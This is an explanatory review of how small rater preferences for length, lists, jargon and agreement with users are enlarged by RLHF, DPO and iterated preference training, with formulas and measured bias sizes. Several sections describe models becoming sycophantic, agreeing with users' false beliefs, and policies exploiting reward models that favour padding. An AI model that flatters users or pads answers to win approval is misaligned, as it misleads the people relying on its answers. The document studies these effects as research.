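# How slight rater biases amplify through iterated preference training

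## Preference training, its rounds, and what counts as amplification

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust a language model towards the answers people chose. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made ChatGPT possible. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as working largely on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

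The people who compare the answers, called raters, have some preferences that have little to do with quality. Suppose that raters see two equally good answers, one longer than the other, and 55% of them pick the longer one. A model trained on many such choices could write the longer kind of answer 55% of the time if it copied the raters' split. If it instead always gave the answer more likely to be approved, it would write the longer kind every time. In practice, developers train the model to win approval but also limit how much it changes, which can produce a rate in between, such as 88%. If they then collect new choices on the new model's answers and train again, the rate may change again, this time starting from the new model's rate.

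Rater bias here means a preference, shared by many raters, for a feature that is not part of an answer's quality. Its size is easiest to express as preference odds, the share of raters who prefer one answer divided by the share who prefer the other. A 55 to 45 split gives odds of 1.22.

### One round of training

A round begins with a model that already follows instructions. The literature calls the model being trained the policy and treats it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Developers randomly sample two answers to each prompt from the policy, so the answers differ, and a rater marks the better one. In some interfaces the rater also records how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes in the chapter on preference data that developers commonly reduce even the eight-step scale to a win or loss before training. The label is also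 relative, so one answer wins even when both are wrong. A slight preference for length and a strong preference for correctness therefore produce the same kind of label on a single pair. The difference in strength appears only over many pairs, in how often the longer answer wins and how often the correct one does.

The usual way to turn these wins into a number is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

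P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The difference in scores equals the logarithm of the preference odds, which for the 55% case is ln 1.22, or about 0.20.

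Developers can't collect human labels for every answer a model might write, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores. It is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each labelled pair, training minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. If every rater had picked the longer answer, training would push the two scores apart without limit. With a split of 55 to 45, the average loss is lowest when the longer answer scores 0.20 higher, and the reward model learns this difference if it fits the data exactly. The reward gap for a feature is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it. In this example, the reward gap for length is 0.20.

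The model is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists ways human choices violate it: people's preferences can be circular, and different raters want different things. In the example, a share of 55% may mean that every rater leans slightly towards length, or that 55 raters in 100 always want the longer answer and 45 never do. If the pairwise labels are pooled without the raters' names, they look the same in both cases, and so does the resulting reward.

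The last step changes the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm has the policy write answers, takes their scores from the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this would run to extremes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, most often the instruction-following model from which training started. The quantity to maximise is

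average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β means strong optimisation, because the policy is penalised only slightly for departing from the reference.

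The penalty is tiny when the policy first moves away from the reference policy, but it grows disproportionately as the policy moves further. Suppose the reference policy writes long answers half the time, and the trained policy differs only in how often it does so. Moving to 55% long answers produces a divergence of only 0.005, while moving to 100% produces ln 2, or about 0.69, which is nearly 140 times as much. There is a known formula for the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, and it can be used to calculate how far a given reward gap will move the policy from the reference.

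Two other procedures use the same components. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged. Increasing N strengthens the optimisation, so the winning answer becomes more extreme. If the developer also fine-tunes the policy on the winners, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions of it have used 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

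Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the policy's probability of the chosen answer and its probability of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference policy. The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of an answer and the reference policy's. DPO assumes the same Bradley-Terry model and pursues the same penalised objective, so a bias in the labels can enter the policy here too.

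### Repeating the round

One round has a weakness because the reward model learns from answers that the starting policy wrote but then scores answers from a policy that training has changed. The further the policy moves, the less its answers resemble the reward model's training data. Developers therefore collect more preferences from raters. Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and cites the 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2 models.

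*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the repeated procedure. In each round, the latest policy writes new pairs of answers and raters label them. The developers then train a new reward model, choose a policy to start from, and optimise it. They can train the reward model on the newest labels alone, on all labels so far, or on a sample of both. They can use the latest reward model or average it with its predecessors. They can start the next policy from the original instruction-following model, from the last round's policy, or from a blend. This last choice directly affects whether a bias can accumulate, especially when the KL penalty is also measured against the last round's policy (a moving reference) rather than the original one (a fixed reference).

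Writers use "online" and "offline" loosely. Offline training uses a fixed collection of labelled pairs, often written by other models, and plain DPO is the standard case. In online training, the policy writes new answers throughout, and each is judged as training proceeds. Iterated training lies between the two, with new answers and labels arriving in batches and a stretch of training after each batch. Raheja and Pochhi describe repeated DPO with fresh pairs as converting an offline method into an online one, though "iterated" is more exact when labels come in batches. Ordinary RLHF is a hybrid because the policy writes new answers during training, but humans don't judge them as they are written. A reward model that stays frozen while the policy changes scores them instead, so no rater sees how the policy is changing within a round.

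### Noise, reward-model error and rater bias

Whether more rounds help or harm depends on what is wrong with the reward, and three different faults all tend to be called "noisy feedback".

The simplest rater error is random noise, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, which favours the short answer as often as the long one. Over 10,000 comparisons of equally good answers, such errors would leave the longer answer's share within about one percentage point of 50%. Noise cannot create a preference where there was none, but it does dilute a real one. If one label in ten is flipped at random, a true 55% preference shows up as 54%.

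Reward-model error arises even when raters make no mistakes, and iterated training is meant to correct it. Suppose the more accurate answers in the labelled pairs happened to contain bullet points. The reward model may score bullet points highly, and the policy will then learn to use them everywhere, even though the raters had no preference for them. In the next round, the raters will see pairs in which the bulleted answer is worse and mark it down. Those labels provide the evidence needed to correct the error in the next reward model.

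Shared rater bias is the 55% lean itself. In this case, the reward model predicts the raters correctly. New labels on new answers repeat the lean because they come from people with the same taste.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a hypothetical case to show how a shared bias differs from noise. A fifth of all labels come from raters under emotional strain, which makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer. This moves the overall share from 50% to 53%, even if the raters don't influence one another. Collecting more labels of the same kind only measures the 53% more precisely. If raters work in clusters under common conditions, their labels also provide less information. With clusters of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent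 ones, while the shift remains at three points. These numbers are illustrative, and whether strain affects real preference raters in this way is still a hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias. It also means that dropping raters who disagree with the majority, a common quality check, doesn't remove the bias and may even increase it.

A small simulation provides similar evidence. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) corrupted the ratings used to train a model that combines the verdicts of several automatic judges. The model still explained more than half of the variation in preferences when 30% of the ratings contained random noise, but less than 40% when half the ratings were systematically distorted. This comparison is only suggestive evidence that systematic distortions do more damage, because they also affected a larger share of the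 ratings.

The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. Wolf and colleagues replace human raters with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, and train models of 70 and 160 million parameters on its labels. Whatever the large model prefers counts as the truth. This design can test whether repetition corrects reward-model error, but it can't test for rater bias, because if the simulated rater favored length, longer answers would count as correct.

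### What counts as amplification

The term "bias amplification" comes from research on classifiers, such as programs that label photographs. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, define it as the tendency of models to amplify biases in their training data, and credit Zhao and colleagues (2017) with the first measure of it. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) computes it as the bias in the model's predictions minus the bias in the data's labels. A result of zero means the predictions are as biased as the labels, not that they are unbiased.

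This subtraction is natural for a classifier, because labels and predictions are the same kind of thing. In preference training the two figures measure different things, since the 55% is a share of choices between two answers and the 88% is a share of the answers a model writes. Amplification here means that a feature becomes more frequent in the policy's answers than the raters' lean alone would warrant, and how much the lean would warrant depends on the benchmark chosen.

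One benchmark for amplification is how often the behaviour occurred before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. They count training as amplifying sycophancy if the trained policy agrees with false beliefs more often than the base policy did. The benchmark works well for sycophancy because no increase could be justified. It is cruder for answer length, since longer answers are sometimes better and part of an increase may be justified.

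Another baseline is the raters' preference share. If 55% of raters prefer one kind of answer, amplification means that the model produces it more than 55% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this baseline when it compares a model's answer probabilities with the preference probabilities implied by the reward model. The baseline suits matters of taste, where a minority has a claim to be served, but it is poorly suited to matters of fact, because a model shouldn't give a wrong answer 10% of the time just because 10% of raters prefer it.

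The remaining benchmark is the rate that the same training would have produced with unbiased raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it in their calculation, comparing two policies that share a reference and a penalty and differ only in whether the bias reached the reward model. This comparison isolates the effect of the bias, but it requires a second set of labels free of the bias, which simulations can supply and real projects rarely have.

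Whether a bias counts as amplified can depend on the baseline. Suppose a base model writes long answers 40% of the time. Training with unbiased raters would bring it to 48%, and training with the 55% raters brings it to 60%. That is an increase of 20 points over the base model, 5 over the preference share and 12 over the model trained with unbiased raters. If the biased training had stopped at 52%, there would be no amplification relative to the preference share, but still an increase over the other two baselines. The comparison with unbiased raters comes closest to measuring whether a slight lean grows, provided it also accounts for the size of the lean. Here the raters choose the longer answer 5 points more often than they should and move the model's output by 12 points, so training has amplified their bias. If the output had moved by only 3 points, training would have damped it.

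This kind of growth can happen at three points. Within a round, the optimiser may turn a small reward gap into a large change in how often a feature appears. Between rounds, the changed policy generates the answers that raters compare next, and it may also be the starting model for the next round. After release, the model's users become raters too. Chat products show two answers and ask which is better, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures, and the company trains on the one the user selects. Picking favourites from a model's outputs is called curation when the picks become later training data. Deployment can also change the raters' preferences, because people who read a model's prose every day may come to like it more or tire of it, while a fixed panel of raters can keep its 55% lean through any number of rounds.

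## Which biases raters have and how large they are

The 55% preference for longer answers was an invented figure, but measured biases are about that size. For most single features, raters comparing ordinary answers choose the one with the favoured feature between 50% and 60% of the time. The measured figure depends on what researchers hold constant, because long answers, for example, also tend to differ from short ones in accuracy, layout and which model wrote them. Raters also prefer familiar wording, which mainly affects the variety of a model's output.

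### Length

Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, type a prompt, see answers from two randomly assigned, anonymous models and vote for one. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a choice model to 115,396 of these votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They estimated how much each of 13 style features adds to an answer's log-odds of winning when the other features, the model that wrote it and its accuracy stay the same. A language model scored accuracy from 0 to 10. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.39.

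Length here is measured on a logarithmic scale, and the spread of lengths in the data suggests that one standard deviation is roughly a threefold difference. An answer twice as long as the other would then win about 56% of the time, close to the invented figure of 55%.

Small differences in accuracy sway raters less than large differences in length. Raters preferred an answer with a perfect accuracy score to an otherwise identical one scored 7 only 57% of the time. By the same estimates, they would prefer the answer scored 7 slightly more often than not if it were three times as long. Serious errors had a larger effect, with raters preferring an answer scored 7 to one scored 3 in 73% of cases.

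People who rate answers one at a time also favour longer ones. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, up to four models answered the same opening prompt and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. It compared only answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the model, the position on the screen and 11 other text features. One standard deviation of length added 5.56 points to the rating, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt. Points don't convert directly into odds, but the ratings within a typical conversation spanned 52 points, so length accounts for a modest part of the spread. In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, length still added 1.84 points.

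Some datasets appear to have a much weaker bias toward longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which chosen answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. This is hard to compare with the Arena result, because a three-word difference would matter much more between one-line replies than between essays.

### Formatting, jargon and vague wording

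Much of the apparent preference for formatting on Arena disappears once length is held constant. Fradkin and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of lists or headers added only 0.02 to 0.03 to an answer's log-odds of winning, and bold text added 0.06. A table raised the chance of winning to 54%, and emoji to 52%. In PRISM, lists and headings added 1.93 points.

Adjusting for measured differences between answers doesn't remove the effect of unmeasured ones. For example, careful answers may contain more lists, and raters may be rewarding the care. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by constructing pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They used 100 queries each for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, list structure and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot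 Arena. For flattery, they generated queries in which the user expresses an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each query and then rewrite the answer to exaggerate one feature, for instance by telling it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. A second rewrite removed the feature. They compared the two rewrites, and not the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three crowdworkers judged each pair by majority vote, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions needed expertise.

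On these pairs, people mostly disliked the padding and the jargon. Excluding ties, a majority of people chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. People were about evenly split on flattery.

Four open reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and the version with more jargon higher in 47.5%. People clearly disliked jargon, but it made close to no difference to which version the models scored higher. On vagueness, the models' scores contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs. On list structure, they matched human choices fairly well, with the structured version scoring higher in 89.5% of pairs and people choosing it at a similar rate. Across all five features, the scores contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges did worse on flattery, choosing the flattering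 version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these errors in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a pooled preference collection used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was labelled better 54.4% of the time. The researchers treat these labels as human choices, so people appear to favour jargon slightly in ordinary answers but reject it in controlled ones. The researchers suggest that a feature is easier to notice in isolation than when mixed with other differences, as it is in ordinary data. A technical answer may also be the more expert one.

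When people reject padded answers but the reward model scores them highly, the error is in the reward model, and new human labels on padded answers could correct it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar correction by retraining the reward models on artificial pairs in which the padded answer is labeled as worse.

Each human figure is based on about 90 pairs, so it is uncertain by eight to ten percentage points either way. Taking the majority of three people's choices also exaggerates individual leanings. If each person chose the longer version 39% of the time on every pair, the majority would choose it about 34% of the time. The reward-model figures show how often one version scored higher but not by how much, so a figure of 60.1% cannot be converted into a reward gap.

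### Confident tone

There is less evidence on tone. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are. The Arena votes don't show assertive answers winning more often than equally accurate ones without the assertive wording, as they should if this error strongly affected choices. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model label answers for assertive and tentative phrasing. Assertive phrasing lowered the log-odds of winning by 0.05 and tentative phrasing by 0.10, so voters slightly disliked tentativeness and showed no measurable liking for assertiveness. However, the labels are coarse, and overestimating accuracy may affect raters' choices more when they are asked specifically about facts.

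### Agreement with the user's view

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known early measurement of these biases. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and fit with the user's beliefs, and a regression predicted the human choice from all 23. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

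This measure doesn't distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) added that distinction. A language model rated how far each answer endorsed the user's claim on a seven-step scale and judged whether the claim deserved endorsement. The researchers applied the method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries.

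The two answers were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of pairs, depending on the dataset. In the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% in Community Alignment. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

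Their figures for inappropriate agreement can be read as less reassuring. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer endorsed a claim that needed correcting in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. The gap is only about two points largely because the two answers were graded the same in 80% of pairs. Where they differed, the wrongly agreeing answer won 55% of the time. It won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and just over half the time in Community Alignment. These comparisons don't adjust for length or other qualities. Three graders also showed only fair to moderate consistency in judging which answer was more agreeable, although all three found a lean in the same direction.

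The main results can be put on a common log-odds scale, where zero means no preference. The shares for agreement leave out ties.

| Feature | Source and data | Held constant | Share choosing it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| One standard deviation longer | Fradkin and colleagues, Arena | Accuracy, model, other style features | 60% | 0.39 |
| Contains a table | Same | Same | 54% | 0.16 |
| Contains emoji | Same | Same | 52% | 0.10 |
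| Tentative phrasing | Same | Same | 48% | −0.10 |
| List structure | Bharadwaj and colleagues, Skywork labels | Prompt only | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Jargon | Same | Prompt only | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| Padding added by rewriting | Same researchers, majority of three people | Rest of the answer, approximately | 33.7% | −0.68 |
| Jargon added by rewriting | Same | Same | 20.9% | −1.33 |
| Matches the user's views | Sharma and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 22 other features | up to about 56% | up to about 0.24 |
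| Inappropriate agreement | Bhattacharjee and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Prompt only | 58% | 0.32 |
| Inappropriate agreement | Same, Chatbot Arena | Prompt only | 55% | 0.21 |
| Inappropriate agreement | Same, Community Alignment | Prompt only | 50.4% | 0.02 |

Shapira and colleagues define rater bias towards agreement as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, taken over pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Converting the overall share into log-odds only approximates this average and can hide strong preferences. Suppose that the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing is absurd. The average share is 50%, which converts to log-odds of 0, or no bias, but the average log-odds is −0.11 because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

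### Why more raters do not remove a shared lean

Using more raters helps when people's tastes differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that the average user slightly favours tables, but that 42% of users prefer an answer without one. A panel of 20 people could easily lean towards or against tables by chance, while a panel of 500 would come much closer to the population average.

Length is different because most people lean the same way. Only 9% of users prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. A panel of 20 would almost certainly favour longer answers, and enlarging it would bring the estimate closer to 0.39 rather than to zero.

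Taking the majority verdict of several raters on each pair can enlarge their bias. If two answers are equally good and each rater independently has a 55% chance of choosing the longer one, a majority of five will choose it 59% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. Majority voting also increases accuracy when the average rater is right. If each rater has a 60% chance of recognising the correct answer, a majority of five finds it 68% of the time. Sharma and colleagues could therefore reasonably suggest combining more people's judgments as a remedy for sycophancy. This works on questions where most raters favour the truth, but backfires where most favour the flattering answer.

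A lean can also be shared because raters work under the same conditions, as in the example of emotionally strained raters from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. If p₀ is the unstrained preference, f the affected share of labels and δ the shift, the overall preference is

p₀ + fδ = 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53.

The corresponding difference in reward rises from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, however many raters there are.

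Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit for this bias but do not show that it exists. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material, and there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort should grow with cumulative exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires companies' internal records. Stable preferences over time, after adjusting for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

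### Rating answers to one's own prompts

The person who writes a prompt may be a more biased judge of the answers than a stranger. Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why a rater might reward agreement with a false belief. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the belief, or may hold the belief and choose the answer that seems true. The second reason, which they call self-agreement, should be strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt, because the writer is the person most likely to hold a mistaken belief expressed in it. Their author-coupling conjecture is therefore that training on prompt writers' ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on independent ratings.

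Flattery may also sway the person being flattered more than someone else reading the same conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

To test the conjecture directly, researchers could collect prompts containing false beliefs, pair an agreeing answer with a correcting one for each, and show the same pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters. If the conjecture is right, the prompt writers will have higher average log-odds of choosing agreement. Including independent raters who hold the same false belief would help identify the cause. If they chose like the prompt writers, self-agreement would be enough to explain the difference. If the prompt writers still favoured agreement more, being addressed personally would seem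 to matter as well. Because the conjecture also covers reward models and policies, researchers would then need to train separate ones on the two sets of labels.

Sharma and colleagues ran something close to the half of this test that uses independent raters. They wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair without internet access, and none of them was the user in the conversation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Some raters may have shared those misconceptions, or the persuasive answers may have convinced them. The study had no comparison group of people rating answers to prompts they had written themselves.

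Existing datasets offer only weak, mixed evidence for the conjecture that raters favour agreement more when judging answers to their own prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined cases where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Among Arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. These results fit the conjecture. But when a user made an invalid claim and seemed open to correction, Arena voters leaned slightly against agreement, while HH-RLHF raters leaned towards it. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of writing the prompt.

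### Bias or genuine preference

People who prefer longer answers may simply want more detail. If so, a model that writes more after training has learned what its users like, and their preference is not a bias. *compar:IA* (2026), by the organisers of the French government's chatbot arena, acknowledges that when users can ask anything, an inclination towards longer or more confident answers is hard to separate from genuine preference.

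Adjusting for accuracy, as Fradkin and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem. Two answers can be equally accurate while one covers more of the question, and a reader who prefers the fuller answer isn't making an error. Some of the 0.39 for length probably reflects a preference for completeness.

The rewritten pairs provide stronger evidence. People on Arena favour longer answers, but the judges recruited by Bharadwaj and colleagues rejected two thirds of the answers that a model had lengthened in a way intended to add no content. The simplest explanation is that people like the content that usually comes with length. But the settings also differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their judges to pay close attention and justify each choice in writing, whereas *compar:IA* warns that some arena users may not read both answers before voting. Hurried voters may treat length as a sign of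 content, which would be a bias even if they do not like padding. Running the rewritten pairs on an arena, with and without a required justification, would help separate these explanations.

Another approach is to compare what people say they want with how they rate answers. Chen and colleagues did this in PRISM, using participants' written feedback. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more, so at least part of the preference is deliberate. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, as one would expect if they were using length as a cue to quality.

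Rater bias is easiest to identify where there is an independent standard of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in medical comparisons, winning answers were longer than losing ones, and raters' preferences were negatively associated with the qualities that matter for clinical safety. A patient may sincerely want the longer answer, but a developer who treats that choice as evidence of safe advice will be misled. Everyday questions have no such standard, so the measured preference for length is better treated as an upper estimate of the bias.

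## How one round of training enlarges a small preference

A single round of training can turn a 55% preference for longer answers into a model that writes them 88% of the time, even if the reward model predicts the raters perfectly and the training algorithm finds the optimal policy. The increase comes from the training objective, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

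### The policy that training aims for

For each prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 becomes an exponent of 2, so the higher-scoring answer's probability rises by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the other's.

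The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in the objective makes the reference terms cancel, which leaves

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better than π*.

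For two answers A and B, dividing one probability by the other removes Z. On the Bradley-Terry scale the difference in rewards is the logarithm of the preference odds, so

new odds of A to B = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and notes that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Training at those values raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained policy gives answer A if the reference policy gave A and B equally often.

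| Raters choosing A | Preference odds | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51% | 1.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 52% | 1.08 | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 1.50 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When β = 1 and the reference policy is evenly split, the trained policy matches the raters' split. A smaller β enlarges the majority, and a larger β shrinks it. At β = 2, a 55% majority would become about 52.5%.

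Training pushes the policy past 55% long answers because the reward gained by going further still outweighs the added penalty. At β = 0.1, going from 50% to 55% raises the average reward by 0.010 and the penalty by 0.0005. Going from 50% to 88% raises them by 0.077 and 0.033. Going to 100% would raise them by 0.100 and 0.069, a smaller net gain than at 88%.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated log-odds of 0.39 in favor of an answer one standard deviation longer. At β = 0.1, this gives odds of about 49 to 1, so a model choosing between two answers that differ this much in length would pick the longer one 98% of the time.

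With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how the minority splits. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour raising the minimum wage and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. Their formula for more than two answers uses the share of people who like each answer best. At β = 0.1, and with a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, the minimum wage would make up 99.996% of the model's answers, compared with 88% against a single rival, because its closest competitor now has 20% support rather than 45%.

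The same arithmetic makes preference training useful. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer, the trained policy gives it 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues point out that overweighting the majority can remove noise, much as a vote does. In HH-RLHF, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random. Slocum and colleagues object to the effect where disagreement reflects differences of opinion or taste, and propose splitting the penalty in two to preserve variety. The formula includes only the size of the majority, so training amplifies a majority preference for padding as much as an equally large one for the truth.

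### What the calculation assumes

Training would reach the 88% if it arrived at the exact optimum. According to Shapira and colleagues, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for this step, approximates that optimum when it runs close to convergence and the policy is flexible enough. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the policy nearer the reference. With DPO, however, the KL constraint holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the policy during training, as Raheja and Pochhi explain.

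The calculation also assumes that both models have unlimited capacity, meaning that the reward model can represent any pattern of preferences and the policy any distribution of answers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs an example with three possible answers in which RLHF returns the reference policy unchanged, whatever the value of β, because its reward model cannot represent the raters' preferences. DPO recovers the right policy from the same preferences. Even with unlimited capacity, the two methods can have different optima. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that this can happen when an assumption behind their equivalence fails, because a policy can then lower the DPO loss by widening the gap between winning and losing answers beyond the RLHF optimum. Applying one formula to both methods is therefore an approximation.

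The remaining assumption is that the reward sits on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a 55% preference corresponds to 0.20. The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reward model that overfits its labels and gives the longer answer 0.40 would push the policy to 98% long answers at β = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, acknowledges that β may in practice correct for such miscalibrated rewards. Predicting amplification from the β in a published training recipe therefore also requires knowing the scale of the rewards.

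Real training can shift a model much less than the table suggests. When Xiao and colleagues trained the open model Llama-2-7B with standard RLHF, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raised its average answer length from 108 to 131. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, the average rose from 89 to 110. They didn't report how strongly their reward models favoured length, so these figures can't be used to test the formula, but they suggest that training may never reach its extreme percentages.

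### Preference collapse

So far the reference policy has favored neither response, but real reference policies usually favor one. Training multiplies the reference policy's odds by the raters' odds, so an existing imbalance can strengthen the raters' preference or override it.

Suppose the reference policy produces answer A nine times as often as B. If 55% of raters prefer A, then training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, and A appears 98.5% of the time. If 55% prefer B instead, A still appears 55% of the time, because the factor of 7.4 in B's favour is smaller than the factor of 9 in A's. If the reference policy favours A by 99 to 1, B becomes the more common answer only if at least 61% of raters prefer it at β = 0.1, or 99% at β = 1.

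When raters are evenly split between two answers, training leaves any imbalance in their frequency exactly as it was. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that reducing the penalty weight β doesn't help the rarer of two equally rewarded answers, because the penalty ties their relative frequency to the reference and equal rewards don't change it. The paper also shows that weak penalties commonly make the ideal policy concentrate on one kind of answer. A better optimiser would only reach that policy more reliably.

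Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained policy virtually ignores a minority preference. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to cause collapse, because the policy earns the most reward by always giving the majority's answer. With the penalty, collapse can still occur if the reference policy almost never writes answer B. The trained policy will then almost never write B either, even if the reward model is perfect and a sizeable group of raters prefers B. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove this dependence on the reference policy.

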